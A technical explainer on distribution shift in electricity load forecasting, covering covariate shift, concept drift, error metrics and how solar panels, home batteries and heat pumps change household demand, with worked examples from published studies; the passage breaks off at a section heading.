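# Distribution shift in electricity load forecasting and its lessons for deployed AI systems

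## Electricity load forecasting and the kinds of distribution shift

Electricity load forecasting predicts how much electric power, or load, a group of customers will draw at a future time. Engineers measure load in kilowatts for a house and in gigawatts for a country. A forecaster fits a model to records of past load and the conditions at the time, then applies it to future days, assuming that they will resemble the recorded ones. When they don't, the data the model receives in use differ systematically from its training data, which statisticians call distribution shift.

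### The day-ahead forecast and its users

*DA-LSTM* (Bayram, Aupke and colleagues, 2023), a paper on household load, defines short-term forecasts as covering a few minutes to days ahead, and medium-term forecasts as covering weeks to a few months. A day-ahead forecast is a short-term forecast that gives the load for every hour, half-hour or quarter-hour of the following day. The forecaster issues it before the electricity market for that day closes.

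The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 543/2013* (2013) requires each transmission system operator, the company that runs the high-voltage grid in its area, to supply a load forecast for every trading interval of the next day. The forecast must be public at least two hours before the market closes, and the operator must update it when something significant changes. Power station owners use it to decide which plants to start and how much fuel to buy, suppliers to decide how much energy to buy for their customers, and grid operators to decide how much spare capacity to keep ready. They make these decisions the day before because supply and demand on a grid must match at every moment, and a large power station can need many hours to start.

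How directly a load forecast determines purchases depends on the market. *A Risk-Based Equilibrium Analysis of Energy Imbalance Reserve in Day-Ahead Electricity Markets* (Ent, Zakeri and colleagues, 2025) describes New England, which made 55% of its electricity from gas in 2024 and where many gas plants buy their fuel at short notice. A plant that has sold nothing in the day-ahead market has little reason to arrange for gas, and in a cold spell gas may be scarce by the time the plant needs it. In 64% of the hours of 2023, buyers in the day-ahead market bought less energy than customers later used, and the gap reached as much as 3,398 megawatts. This gap is the difference between purchases and use, not a forecast error. The operator often had to find the remaining energy after the market had closed. Since 28 February 2025, the market has had to secure enough energy and reserve to cover the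 operator's load forecast, so an error in that forecast now directly affects how much New England buys.

If a load forecast is too low, the grid operator has to find power at the last minute, usually at a high price, or cut customers off. If it is too high, plants burn fuel or stand ready for load that never comes. During Winter Storm Elliott in the United States in December 2022, most of the organisations that balance the affected grids forecast too little load. Power Magazine, citing the federal inquiry, reported that one organisation's day-ahead forecast for 23 December was as much as 11.6% too low.

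During Winter Storm Fern in January 2026, forecasts were instead too high. PJM, the grid operator for much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, expected load to break its all-time winter record and exceed 140 gigawatts on several days, but load stayed below 140 gigawatts throughout, according to its market monitor, Monitoring Analytics (2026). PJM (2026) attributed the error to milder temperatures than forecast and to long closures of schools and government offices. Demand in Texas was also lower than forecast, and ERCOT's *Post Event Report Winter Storm Fern* (2026) gives increased cloud cover as one reason.

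### Inputs and output

Day-ahead models take much the same ingredients everywhere. *State-Space Models Win the IEEE DataPort Competition* (2021), an account of the winning entry in a forecasting contest, has a typical list:

- Calendar: the hour, the day of the week, the position in the year (from 0 on 1 January to 1 on 31 December) and a slow trend.
- Weather forecasts: temperature, cloud cover, pressure and wind. The entry also used smoothed versions of temperature, which carry some memory of earlier days. That helps because buildings warm and cool slowly.
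- Past load: the load a week earlier and the latest load available. Because of a delay in the contest's data, the latest value was one day old for the hours before 8 a.m. and two days old for the rest.

Temperature is the most important weather input. Load tends to form a V when plotted against temperature, rising in the cold as heaters run and in the heat as air conditioners run. *Local Short Term Electricity Load Forecasting* (2017) found this V in data from both Hvaler, Norway, and the United States, though with clearly different shapes, and cites one competition dataset in which temperature can explain more than 70% of the variance of load. Load also varies regularly with the calendar. *A comparative assessment of deep learning models for day-ahead load forecasting* (2023) reports that on Portuguese holidays the morning rise comes later because people get up later, load drops during working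 hours, and the evening peak comes later than its usual 8 p.m.

The simplest forecast is a persistence forecast, which repeats an earlier load value, such as yesterday's load at the same hour. Forecasters use it as a baseline because if a more complex model can't beat it, the added complexity hasn't improved accuracy.

Let *y* be the load in a given hour and *x* the list of inputs for that hour. The forecaster has many past pairs (*x*, *y*) and looks for a function *f* such that *f*(*x*) is close to *y*. For tomorrow, the forecaster has only *x*. Even a perfect *f* can miss, because the temperatures in *x* are forecasts, and errors in them caused part of PJM's error in January 2026. The school closures are a different problem, because a calendar input that marks ordinary school days and holidays has no entry for a snow day.

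### Covariate shift and concept drift

The pairs (*x*, *y*) follow some joint distribution, which splits into two factors:

$$P(x, y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x)$$

Either factor can change. The first, *P*(*x*), is how often each combination of inputs occurs, and the second, *P*(*y*|*x*), is the distribution of loads for each combination.

Under **covariate shift**, *P*(*x*) changes and *P*(*y*|*x*) does not. For example, a town where winter nights usually stay above freezing might have two weeks at −10 °C one January. A household there with electric heaters keeps its old heating habits, so it draws as much power at any given temperature as it would have before, but many more hours are very cold. A model with the right curve at every temperature would lose no accuracy, but few models have one. The forecaster was fitted to hardly any hours at −10 °C, so its predictions there are close to guesses,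 and those hours now count for much more in its average error.

Under **concept drift**, *P*(*y*|*x*) itself changes. Suppose the household buys an electric car and charges it from eleven at night. During charging, the load is now several kilowatts higher than it was at the same hour, weekday and temperature before the purchase. The old model is wrong however well it once fitted, and more data from before the purchase would not fix it. Bayram and colleagues list electric cars among the causes of such changes, along with other new appliances and a change in the number of people in the home. Solar panels and heat pumps can also cause them.

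Papers define "concept drift" differently. *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) calls a change in *P*(*y*|*x*) "real" concept drift and a change in *P*(*x*) "virtual" drift. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (Webb, Hyde and colleagues, 2015) and *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) use the term for any change in the joint distribution, which makes covariate shift one kind of concept drift. The narrow sense, a change in *P*(*y*|*x*), is more useful to a forecaster because the two changes are detected differently. A run of −10 °C nights shows up in the inputs before anyone has metered the load. A change in *P*(*y*|*x*) may not show up in the inputs at all, and as Gama and colleagues point out, methods for handling it typically rely on feedback about how good past predictions were. Load forecasters have the advantage of getting that feedback from meters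 within a day or so.

Which of the two a forecaster faces also depends on what went into *x*. Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, work this out for causes that nobody has recorded. Their example is medical: sicker patients are likelier to get a treatment and less likely to recover, so when the mix of severity changes, the observed link between treatment and recovery can change too, though the treatment works as it did before. A household version is easy to build. Say a home draws 1.0 kW at noon on a weekday when somebody is in and 0.3 kW when it is empty. With somebody in on one weekday out of five, the average noon load is 0.2 × 1.0 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.44 kW. Then the occupant starts to work from home four days out of five, and the average becomes 0.86 kW. In symbols, with *c* for occupancy,

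$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_c P(y \mid x, c)\,P(c \mid x)$$

and the left side moves because *P*(*c*|*x*) has moved, while *P*(*y*|*x*, *c*) has stayed put. A forecaster with occupancy among the inputs meets covariate shift, and a good model copes. A forecaster without it meets concept drift: the same hour and the same weather go with nearly double the load.

In *Adaptive Probabilistic Forecasting of Electricity (Net-)Load*, de Vilmarest, Browell and colleagues (2023) forecast net load (consumption minus local generation) for the fourteen regions of the British grid. When they withheld the installed solar and wind capacity from a model fitted to data up to the end of 2018, its error in 2019 rose by more than 10%.

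### Sudden, gradual and recurring change

A regime is a period or state in which the relation between load and its causes is roughly stable. The shift from one regime to another can be fast or slow. Webb and colleagues define four measures of a drift. Magnitude is the distance between the distributions at its start and end, and duration is how long it lasts. Path length is the total change along the way, including change that later reverses, and rate is how fast the distribution is changing at a given moment. They call a drift abrupt if its duration is below a threshold that the user chooses. For a load forecaster, a sensible threshold is probably the time it takes to collect enough new days of data to refit the model.

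In sudden change, one regime replaces another almost at once. The lockdowns of 2020 are the usual example. Gradual change takes longer, and Gama and colleagues distinguish two kinds. Incremental change passes through intermediate states, as when a sensor slowly wears out, whereas in gradual change proper the old and new patterns alternate for a while before the new one settles in. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) notes that some researchers treat incremental change as a variant of gradual change. I suspect the scale of the forecast matters more to grid operators than this disagreement, since installing a car charger changes one house's load suddenly, while ten thousand installations over several years change the city's load gradually.

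Recurring change brings back an earlier regime. A household whose grown children come home every university vacation switches between two patterns of use several times a year, and the previous summer's records become useful again each June. If the calendar inputs mark those weeks, the model can treat the switch as an ordinary effect of *x*.

A single odd day is an outlier rather than one of these kinds of shift. Gama and colleagues classify one-off deviations this way and warn against adapting to them. The closures of January 2026 were probably outliers too. A forecaster who refitted a model to those days would have carried the error into the following week, when schools had reopened.

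### Measuring the error

Take a small town over four hours, with loads in megawatts:

| Hour | Forecast | Actual load | Error (actual − forecast) | Squared error | Absolute error as % of load |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 20 | −2 | 4 | 10% |
| 2 | 36 | 40 | 4 | 16 | 10% |
| 3 | 54 | 50 | −4 | 16 | 8% |
| 4 | 42 | 50 | 8 | 64 | 16% |

The **root-mean-square error** (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared error:

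$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{n}\textstyle\sum_t (y_t - \hat{y}_t)^2} = \sqrt{100/4} = 5 \text{ MW}$$

where *ŷ* is the forecast. Squaring makes large misses count for more: hour 4 alone contributes 64 of the 100.

An error of 5 MW is small for a city but far too large for a village, so forecasters often divide the error by a measure of how much the load varies. The **normalised RMSE** (nRMSE) of a single series is its RMSE divided by the standard deviation of the actual load in the test period. The four loads average 40 MW, their squared distances from that average sum to 600, and the standard deviation is √(600/4) ≈ 12.2 MW. With an RMSE of 5 MW, the nRMSE is 5/12.2 ≈ 0.41. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecast that gives the test period's average in every hour scores 1. For several regions at once, de Vilmarest and colleagues average the squared nRMSEs and take the square root.

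Persistence forecasts, which reuse an earlier value as the prediction, provide reference points for the scale. On the British regions in 2019, the value from a week earlier scored 0.691 and the value from two days earlier scored 0.767. On the daily load of seven American cities in 2020, where the data came without delay, the previous day's value scored 0.455 and the previous week's scored 0.777.

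The **mean absolute percentage error** (MAPE) is the average of the last column of the table: (10 + 10 + 8 + 16)/4 = 11%. According to S&P Global, grid operators typically judge their forecasts by MAPE. The same article quotes the energy expert Alison Silverstein's objection that "what matters is not the mean but the misses". This is a strong objection, because a year has 8,760 hours and one evening of very bad forecasts hardly changes the average. RMSE only partly addresses this problem, since it is also an average.

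MAPE's second weakness is that it can become very large when load is close to zero, which is why de Vilmarest and colleagues avoid it for net load. Suppose rooftop solar cuts the first hour's net load from 20 MW to 1 MW and the forecast is still 2 MW too high. The percentage error for that hour is now 200%, and MAPE rises from 11% to 58.5%, although the errors in megawatts haven't changed. If net load is zero in any hour, MAPE is undefined. The change in load also distorts nRMSE, which falls from 0.41 to about 0.25 because the load now varies more, and this increases the divisor.

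The **pinball loss** scores a different kind of forecast. A quantile forecast at level *q* is a load that the forecaster expects the actual load to stay below with probability *q*. Its loss is

$$\rho_q(y, \hat{y}_q) = \begin{cases} q\,(y - \hat{y}_q) & \text{if } y \ge \hat{y}_q \\ (1-q)\,(\hat{y}_q - y) & \text{if } y < \hat{y}_q \end{cases}$$

With *q* = 0.9 and a forecast of 50 MW, the loss is 9 if the actual load is 60 MW and 1 if it is 40 MW. Forecasting the true quantile gives the lowest loss on average.

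The lopsidedness matches the economics of reserves. *Grid-Oriented Probabilistic Load Forecasting for AI Data Centers* (2026) considers an operator who pays *c*<sub>R</sub> for each kilowatt of reserve and *c*<sub>S</sub> for each kilowatt of shortfall. One more kilowatt of reserve costs *c*<sub>R</sub> for certain and saves *c*<sub>S</sub> whenever there would have been a shortfall, so adding reserve lowers the expected cost until the probability of a shortfall falls to *c*<sub>R</sub>/*c*<sub>S</sub>. If reserve costs a tenth as much as shortfall, the cheapest amount of reserve is the 0.9 quantile of the need for it. De Vilmarest and colleagues report that British operators hold enough reserve for all but about four hours a year. By the same arithmetic, that policy would be the cheapest if a shortfall cost about two thousand times as much as reserve.

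At ordinary market prices, forecasting too low can cost less than forecasting too high. *Reliable Grid Forecasting* (2026) estimates from Californian prices that it costs 0.78 times as much, which makes a quantile slightly below the median, about 0.44, the cheapest forecast.

Each of these scores is an average over test cases and estimates the expected error under the distribution that produced those cases. People who rely on the model need the expected error under the distribution in which they will use it. The two errors agree only if the distributions are alike in the respects that matter, and this holds for machine learning in general. Poenaru-Olaru, Sallou and colleagues (2025) study models that predict computer failures. In *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining*, they note that learning algorithms assume similar data in training and evaluation, and that this assumption often fails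 in the real world. Developers of AI systems, such as language models and agents that carry out multi-step tasks, also publish test scores, and people cite those scores to justify using the systems on other tasks and at later dates.

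## How solar panels, batteries and heat pumps change household demand

A forecaster's test score is a poor guide to next year's error if customers install equipment in the meantime that changes how they draw power. Solar panels, home batteries and heat pumps do this in different ways. Panels subtract their output from a home's consumption, a battery moves demand from one hour to another, and a heat pump adds a load that rises steeply in the cold. At any moment the electricity meter registers

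$$\text{net load} = \text{consumption} - \text{solar output} + \text{battery charging}$$

Consumption includes the heat pump's electricity use, and battery charging is negative while the battery discharges. When net load is negative, the home feeds power into the grid.

### Solar panels

Suppose 1,000 homes each use 1 kW at noon. A home with solar panels draws nothing from the grid under a clear sky, when its panels produce the full 1 kW, and 0.3 kW under cloud, when they produce only 0.7 kW.

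| Homes with solar | Net load, clear sky | Net load, cloud | Swing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | 860 kW | 902 kW | 42 kW |
| 95% | 50 kW | 335 kW | 285 kW |

Each home with panels adds 0.3 kW to the difference between sunny and cloudy load and takes at least 0.7 kW off the total, so the possible error grows as the load shrinks. If a forecaster expects sun and gets cloud, the forecast is less than 5% too low when 14% of homes have solar, but the actual load is almost seven times the forecast when 95% do.

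Clouds also affect many homes at once, whereas people boil kettles at different times. In *Effect of electric vehicles, heat pumps, and solar panels on low-voltage feeders*, Becker, Smet and colleagues (2024) measured this effect using 42,089 smart-meter records from Flanders, Belgium. They simulated feeders, the cables that each supply a street or a few streets, by drawing homes at random, adding up a year of quarter-hourly readings and recording the extremes, repeating this 10,000 times for each feeder size. With 250 homes, the highest total draw was only 20% to 25% of the sum of the homes' individual maxima. For power fed into the grid, the figure was roughly 65% to 75%. The second figure is probably too low for a real street, because the simulated feeders mixed homes from all over Flanders, which don't share the same clouds.

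### Installed capacity as an input

Let *c* be the homes' consumption, *k* their installed solar capacity and *r* the sunshine, measured as output per kilowatt of capacity. Without batteries, net load is

$$y = c - k \cdot r$$

In the example, *c* is 1,000 kW, *r* is 1 under a clear sky and 0.7 under cloud, and *k* grows from 140 to 950 kW.

If the forecaster's inputs include both *r* and *k*, the growth in solar is covariate shift. Only the values of *k* have changed, and any given combination of sunshine and capacity goes with the same load as before, so *P*(*y*|*r*, *k*) is unchanged. If the forecaster leaves *k* out, as de Vilmarest and colleagues did in their British test, the same growth is concept drift. A clear noon goes with 860 kW in the early data and 50 kW in the later data, so *P*(*y*|*r*) has changed. Capacity has the same role here as occupancy had in the example of the person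 who began to work from home.

Including *k* does not guarantee a good forecast. If *k* never varied in the training data, the model can't have learned its effect. If *k* grew only a little, say from 100 to 140 kW, the result depends on the type of model. A model that multiplies *k* by *r* can recover the exact relation from that narrow range and will still be right at 950 kW. A model that only adds up separate effects of each input can't represent the product. With the other inputs fixed, a model built from ordinary decision trees gives the same forecast for every *k* above the largest in its training data. The forecaster can at least see *k* growing before it causes errors, and can build the formula into the model.

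Recent load partly makes up for a missing *k*, since yesterday's load already reflects all the installed panels. Suppose a model learned from the early data that cloud adds 42 kW, and is still in use when 95% of homes have solar panels. Yesterday was clear and the load was 50 kW. The model correctly forecasts 50 kW if tomorrow is also clear, but if it is cloudy, the model forecasts 92 kW and the actual load is 335 kW. The error appears when the weather changes, which is when a grid operator most needs the forecast.

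Solar capacity is growing fast enough for this to matter within a year. The capacity of British systems of up to 10 kW, the size that fits on a house, grew by about 17%, from 5.4 GW in February 2025 to 6.3 GW in February 2026, according to the government data in pv magazine's *UK solar deployment hits 22 GW as more large projects commissioned* (2026). The UK government's *First regional solar breakdown as installations hit record highs* (2026) counts nearly 172,000 new installations of all sizes from January to July 2026. Germany added nearly 8 GW of solar in six months, reaching a total of about 128 GW by the middle of 2026, according to its environment agency, Umweltbundesamt (2026).

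German forecasters can look up *k*. *Growth in renewable energy in 2025* (2026), from the German network regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that owners must register every generator and battery they connect to the grid. But the register does not record habits. Owners of solar panels may start to run appliances at noon to use their own power, and Becker and colleagues think daytime car charging of this kind explains why homes with electric cars fed power into the grid less simultaneously than other homes. If *c* changes in this way, *P*(*y*|*r*, *k*) also changes, and the forecaster faces concept drift even with *k* among the inputs.

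### Batteries

A home battery charges and discharges by a control rule. A simple rule for a home with solar is to charge whenever the panels produce more than the home uses and discharge whenever they produce less. The meter stays at zero until the battery is full, empty or delivering as much power as it can.

The median home battery in Germany can deliver 7 kW and store 10.5 kWh, and *Electricity Demand Forecasting in Future Grid States* (2025) uses this size in its simulation of the town of Haßfurt. In a simple example that ignores battery losses, a home with this battery uses a steady 0.5 kW from six in the evening to eight in the morning, or 7 kWh in all. After a sunny day the battery is full, and the home draws nothing from the grid all night. If a dull day leaves only 3 kWh in the battery, it runs out at midnight and the home starts drawing 0.5 kW from the grid. The load at three in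 the morning now depends on the previous day's sunshine, which forecasters of night-time demand previously had little reason to include.

One of the Flemish homes shows this pattern. It drew almost no power from the grid at any hour between April and September, and sent power back in the middle of the day. Becker and colleagues infer that it had a battery, but they had no record of which homes had batteries, so they couldn't measure how batteries affect a whole feeder.

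The rule that controls a home battery can also change while the battery stays the same. On a tariff with hourly prices, an owner might set the battery to charge from the grid in the cheapest hours, which would move its demand to those hours whatever the weather. For a forecaster who knows the battery's size but not its rule, this change is concept drift, and it can happen overnight in every home that gets the same software update.

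Some rules use a load forecast. Semmelmann, Hertel and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of heat pumps on day-ahead energy community load forecasting*, simulated a shared battery for 21 homes with heat pumps in Hamelin, Germany. For each hour *t* of the next day, the rule picks a battery power *b*<sub>t</sub>, positive for charging, that minimises

$$\sum_t (\hat{y}_t + b_t)^2$$

where *ŷ*<sub>t</sub> is the forecast load. The squares favour a flat profile: two hours at 2 and 4 kW give 4 + 16 = 20, while two hours at 3 kW give 18. The battery must stay within its power and storage limits and may complete at most one full cycle a day on average.

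With the most useful forecast tested, the battery cut the year's highest load by 5.7 kW, or 57% of the reduction possible with a perfect forecast. With some of the weakest forecasts, it barely cut the peak or even raised it. On the day of the highest load, one of these models predicted an afternoon peak, but the peak came in the morning, so the battery did little to reduce it. When a battery follows a forecast, errors in the forecast change the load as well as the operator's plans. Average error was only a rough guide to which forecasts helped. Two models with low errors barely reduced the peak because they got the shape of the load wrong on the peak day.

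### Heat pumps

A heat pump uses electricity to move heat from the outdoor air or the ground into a building. Its efficiency, called the coefficient of performance, is the heat it delivers divided by the electricity it uses, so

$$\text{electricity} = \frac{\text{heat demand}}{\text{efficiency}}$$

Suppose a house needs 3 kW of heat when it is 5 °C outside, and its heat pump has an efficiency of 3.5 at that temperature. The pump draws 3/3.5 ≈ 0.86 kW of electricity. At −10 °C the house needs 6 kW of heat and the efficiency falls to 2.2, so the pump draws 6/2.2 ≈ 2.73 kW. Electricity demand has more than tripled, while heat demand has only doubled. With plain electric heaters, whose efficiency is 1, electricity demand would also have doubled, from 3 kW to 6 kW.

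Heat demand doubles because a house loses heat roughly in proportion to the difference between indoor and outdoor temperature. At 20 °C indoors, that difference grows from 15 to 30 degrees. The fall in efficiency follows from thermodynamics. A pump that takes heat from a source at temperature *T*<sub>c</sub> and delivers it at *T*<sub>h</sub>, both in kelvins, can't exceed

$$\text{maximum efficiency} = \frac{T_h}{T_h - T_c}$$

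Cold weather lowers *T*<sub>c</sub>, and most heating systems also raise *T*<sub>h</sub> by sending hotter water to the radiators. In *Estimation of energy efficiency of heat pumps in residential buildings*, Brudermueller, Potthoff and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,023 heat pumps from one manufacturer in homes across ten European countries. Their fitted line gives a water temperature of about 37 °C when it is 5 °C outside and 41 °C when it is −10 °C. For a pump that draws heat from the air, the theoretical maximum efficiency then falls from 9.7 to 6.2. If the pump achieves 36% of the maximum in both cases, its efficiency falls from 3.5 to 2.2, as in the example.

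The pumps in the field did worse in the cold. A straight line fitted to the measurements gives an average efficiency of 3.6 at 5 °C but only 1.7 at −10 °C, where the example house would draw 3.5 kW. These figures include the pumps' electric backup heaters, which may explain part of the drop. The line may also fit badly at the cold end, where there are probably few measurements.

Either way, the load curve gets steeper as the temperature falls. Under the same assumptions, the example house draws 0.46 kW at 10 °C. A forecaster who drew a straight line through the loads at 10 °C and 5 °C and extended it to −10 °C would predict 2.05 kW, a quarter below the actual 2.73 kW. This is an error under covariate shift, as in the earlier example of a town's rare cold spell.

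When a heat pump replaces a gas boiler, the house's electricity demand, which hardly depended on temperature before, begins to depend on it. For a whole town, load is roughly *c* + *m*·*q*(*T*), where *m* is the number of heat pumps, *q*(*T*) is what an average one draws at outdoor temperature *T*, and *c* is the rest of the load. As with solar capacity, growth in *m* is covariate shift for a forecaster who includes *m* as an input and concept drift for one who doesn't.

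A trend term is a poor substitute for *m*, because installations don't grow steadily. British installers fitted 9% more heat pumps in existing homes in 2025 than in 2024, but 22% fewer in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier (20,895 against 26,768), according to the energy ministry's *Heat pump deployment statistics* (DESNZ, 2026). In Germany, heat pumps' share of new heating units sold rose from 27.1% in 2024 to 47.7% in 2025, according to Umweltbundesamt's *Marktentwicklung Wärmeerzeuger* (2026). Heat pump sales rose from about 193,000 to 299,000 even though the total market shrank.

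Even an exact count of heat pumps doesn't capture the large differences between them. Between −6 and −3 °C, 11% of the air-source pumps that Brudermueller and colleagues studied had a median efficiency below 2, while 18% were between 3 and 3.5. The less efficient group needs at least one and a half times as much electricity for the same heat. In *Rapidly Trainable Large-Scale Probabilistic Heat Pump Load Forecasting*, Semmelmann and Brudermueller (2025) found that cold weather raised the loads of 1,193 Swiss homes with heat pumps and widened their spread. They scaled each home's load by its own peak before fitting a model, so a forecaster can apply the model to a home with no records if the size of its heat pump and the corresponding peak load are known.

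### Measured effects on peak load

In the Hamelin data, heat pumps raised the combined peak load of the 21 homes from 20.1 to 80.1 kW, or by almost 3 kW per home. Becker and colleagues report a much smaller effect on simulated feeders with 40 homes, where the peak was 1.2 kW per home higher when every home had a heat pump than when none did.

Several differences between the studies could explain the gap. Semmelmann and colleagues metered the heat pumps separately, so they compared the same homes with and without them. Those pumps also had electric backup heaters. Becker and colleagues compared different Flemish homes. The 862 with heat pumps belonged to people who had asked for detailed metering, and were probably newer and better insulated than most. The records cover 2022, which had no extreme cold. Becker and colleagues expect that insulation and milder weather make their figure too low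 for the homes that will get heat pumps later.

Heat pumps also changed the time of peak demand. On Flemish feeders without heat pumps or electric cars, the highest load of the year typically came at about six in the evening on a cold winter day. Where every home had a heat pump, it came most often between six and ten in the morning. The peak fell on the coldest day, as grid planners have traditionally assumed, only where many homes heated with electricity.

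Very cold days in Belgium tend to be clear, which complicates the relation between temperature and net load. During a cold spell in December 2022, solar panels pushed the midday load of some feeders below zero. The highest load usually came on the last day, which was cold and cloudy, and on feeders with heat pumps the load stayed almost level all that day. A model trained on the earlier days with temperature but not sunshine as an input would have associated cold with low net load at noon, and badly underestimated the midday load on the last day.

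These relations may already have changed. In January 2023, after the records end, Flanders began to base part of household grid charges on each customer's monthly peaks, which gives people a reason to spread out their demand. The data also overrepresents homes with solar panels, which made up about 76% of the sample, compared with 18% of homes in Flanders.

### Measured effects on forecast accuracy

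Semmelmann and colleagues compared several forecasting methods on the Hamelin homes, first on the household load alone and then with the heat pumps included. At the start of each month of 2020, they trained each model on the previous twelve months of data, then used it to forecast each day of that month. The methods included a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, and a Transformer, the type of neural network that underlies large language models.

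| Load and method | RMSE | MAPE | nRMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household only, random forest | 1.36 kW | 12.8% | 0.51 |
| Household only, Transformer | 1.35 kW | 13.2% | 0.51 |
| With heat pumps, random forest | 3.27 kW | 17.2% | 0.37 |
| With heat pumps, Transformer | 2.78 kW | 13.8% | 0.32 |

The nRMSE values follow from the share of variance each model explained. With heat pumps, the error in kilowatts more than doubled, but nRMSE fell because the load's variability grew even more. Whether heat pumps made this load harder to forecast therefore depends on the measure, and the operator of the local transformer has to cover the error in kilowatts.

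Heat pumps also changed the ranking of the methods. The two were level on household load, but the Transformer's RMSE was 15% lower with heat pumps. Household load resembles the load at the same hour on other days, whereas heat pump load resembles the load in the hours just before, so a method that suits one need not suit the other. Metering the heat pumps separately hardly improved the best forecasts. The models used actual weather instead of a weather forecast, so all the errors would be somewhat larger in practice.

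The Transformer's advantage doesn't extend to single heat pumps. Lüdecke, Justi and colleagues (2026) forecast 308 of them individually in *Comparing Load-Forecasts of Residential Heatpumps with Transformer and XGB on Field Data*, and boosted decision trees did as well as the Transformer or slightly better. For most pumps, their main model explained only about 15% of the variance, because residents' habits and hot-water use are irregular. In a test on one of the more regular pumps, models that weren't given past load explained none of the variance, while leaving out temperature made little difference. This is compatible with the physics, since yesterday's load already reflects the size of the house, the quality of the pump and weather that is usually similar to today's.

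vom Scheidt, Dong and colleagues, in *Probabilistic Forecasting of Household Loads*, compared homes with and without solar and electric heating. They took smart-meter data from the Chicago area for 2016, simulated the output of 6.9 kW solar systems and subtracted it from the load of half the profiles. This gave four groups of ten. They assumed that solar owners don't change their habits, because the local tariff gave them no reason to. Four neural networks then forecast quantiles of the net load one hour ahead, and the table gives the average pinball loss in kWh for three of them. The GRU and the LSTM are networks that read a series step by step and keep a memory of it.

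| Homes | GRU with weather | LSTM with weather | LSTM without weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither technology | 0.199 | 0.202 | 0.190 |
| Electric heating | 0.206 | 0.212 | 0.206 |
| Solar | 0.137 | 0.139 | 0.139 |
| Both | 0.135 | 0.139 | 0.151 |

vom Scheidt and colleagues conclude that the GRU is best for every group with new technology. The margins are thin, though. For electric heating, its lead over the LSTM without weather is 0.0001 kWh, and for solar, a simpler network not shown in the table comes equally close. The value of weather data is clearer. It made the LSTM worse for homes with neither technology and cut its loss by about 8% for homes with both.

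The low loss for solar homes is surprising, given how much cloud can change their net load. The short horizon probably helps, because the last hour's net load already reflects the current cloud, while a day-ahead forecaster has no such recent reading. The panels also add no error at night, when they produce nothing. With only ten homes in each group, a few unusual ones can shift the averages, and every model did very badly on at least one home with electric heating.

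The inputs included neither sunshine nor solar capacity. Omitting capacity did no harm here, because each home had its own model and its panels stayed the same all year. The experiment therefore shows how well a model can forecast a solar home's net load after training on net load from the same home, but not how well a model trained before the panels were installed would have done.

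## Telling a harder forecasting task from an outdated model

When a forecasting model's errors grow after homes on a street install solar panels, the model may be out of date because it was trained on homes without them. The new load may also be harder to forecast, so that even a model trained on it would make larger errors than the old model made on the old load. New training data helps only with the first problem, so it is useful to know how much each problem contributes to the increase.

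### Splitting the increase in error

Let *P* be the old regime and *Q* the new one, and let *f*<sub>P</sub> and *f*<sub>Q</sub> be the models that one method produces from data of each regime. *R*<sub>Q</sub>(*f*<sub>P</sub>) is then the error of the old model in the new regime, and the other combinations follow the same pattern. The forecaster sees the error rise from *R*<sub>P</sub>(*f*<sub>P</sub>) to *R*<sub>Q</sub>(*f*<sub>P</sub>). Subtracting and adding *R*<sub>Q</sub>(*f*<sub>Q</sub>) splits this rise in two:

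$$R_Q(f_P) - R_P(f_P) = \underbrace{[R_Q(f_P) - R_Q(f_Q)]}_{\text{outdated-model loss}} + \underbrace{[R_Q(f_Q) - R_P(f_P)]}_{\text{difficulty change}}$$

Outdated-model loss compares two models on the same new data, while difficulty change compares the two regimes, each with its own model. The equation is plain arithmetic, so it holds for RMSE, MAPE or any other score.

This example uses the same 1,000 homes at noon, with half of all days clear and half cloudy. The forecaster has no weather forecast and issues the same number every day. When 14% of homes have solar, the load is 860 kW on clear days and 902 kW on cloudy days. The best single forecast is the midpoint, 881 kW, with an RMSE of 21 kW. When 95% have solar, the load is 50 kW on clear days and 335 kW on cloudy days, so the best forecast is 192.5 kW, with an RMSE of 142.5 kW. A forecaster who still issues 881 kW has an RMSE of 703.1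 kW. The RMSE has risen by 682.1 kW from the original 21 kW, of which 560.6 kW is outdated-model loss and 121.5 kW is difficulty change.

Retraining removes the 560.6 kW but leaves the 121.5 kW. A perfect cloud forecast would remove the rest, since the load in this example depends on nothing else. Difficulty change therefore depends on the inputs and the method as well as the grid, and a forecaster who can't reduce it by retraining may still reduce it with a better input.

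Whether a forecasting task counts as harder also depends on the measure of error. Semmelmann and colleagues trained separate models for the Hamelin homes with and without heat pumps, so the differences in error reflect the difficulty of the task rather than an outdated model. With heat pumps, the task was harder as measured by RMSE, which rose, but easier as measured by nRMSE, which fell.

### Why the new model is only an estimate

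Ideally, *f*<sub>Q</sub> would be the best model that the method could learn from unlimited data of the new regime. In practice the forecaster has a few months of data, and a model trained on so little is usually worse than that ideal. Its extra error makes outdated-model loss look too small and difficulty change too large, by the same amount. If *f*<sub>Q</sub> is bad enough, the measured outdated-model loss is negative, and retraining on the new data alone would make the forecasts worse.

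Moosbrugger, Seiler and colleagues (2025), in *Load Forecasting for Households and Energy Communities*, give an idea of how large this effect can be. They randomly grouped London households into 20 communities of 50 homes and forecast each community's load for the last quarter of 2013, using between 2 and 15 months of earlier data. The table gives the mean absolute error as a percentage of average load. One version of the LSTM started from scratch, and the other first trained on standard load profiles, average daily demand curves for a type of customer.

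| Training data | LSTM from scratch | LSTM with prior training | Load a week earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 18.35% | 14.87% | 12.79% |
| 6 months | 14.55% | 13.46% | 12.79% |
| 9 months | 11.60% | 11.56% | 12.79% |
| 12 months | 10.79% | 10.84% | 12.79% |
| 15 months | 10.77% | 10.77% | 12.79% |

The test quarter was the same in every row, so its difficulty did not change. But a forecaster who used the two-month network as *f*<sub>Q</sub> would mistake four to eight percentage points of avoidable error for difficulty. Part of that error is seasonal, because the network's training data came from August and September and included no winter evenings. With less than nine months of data, using last week's load as the forecast gives a better estimate of the achievable error.

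A poor choice of network, like too little data, can make a forecasting task look harder than it is. With twelve months of data and prior training, an LSTM with 80,000 adjustable parameters had an error of 12.46%, compared with 10.84% for one with 5,000.

### The Haßfurt simulation

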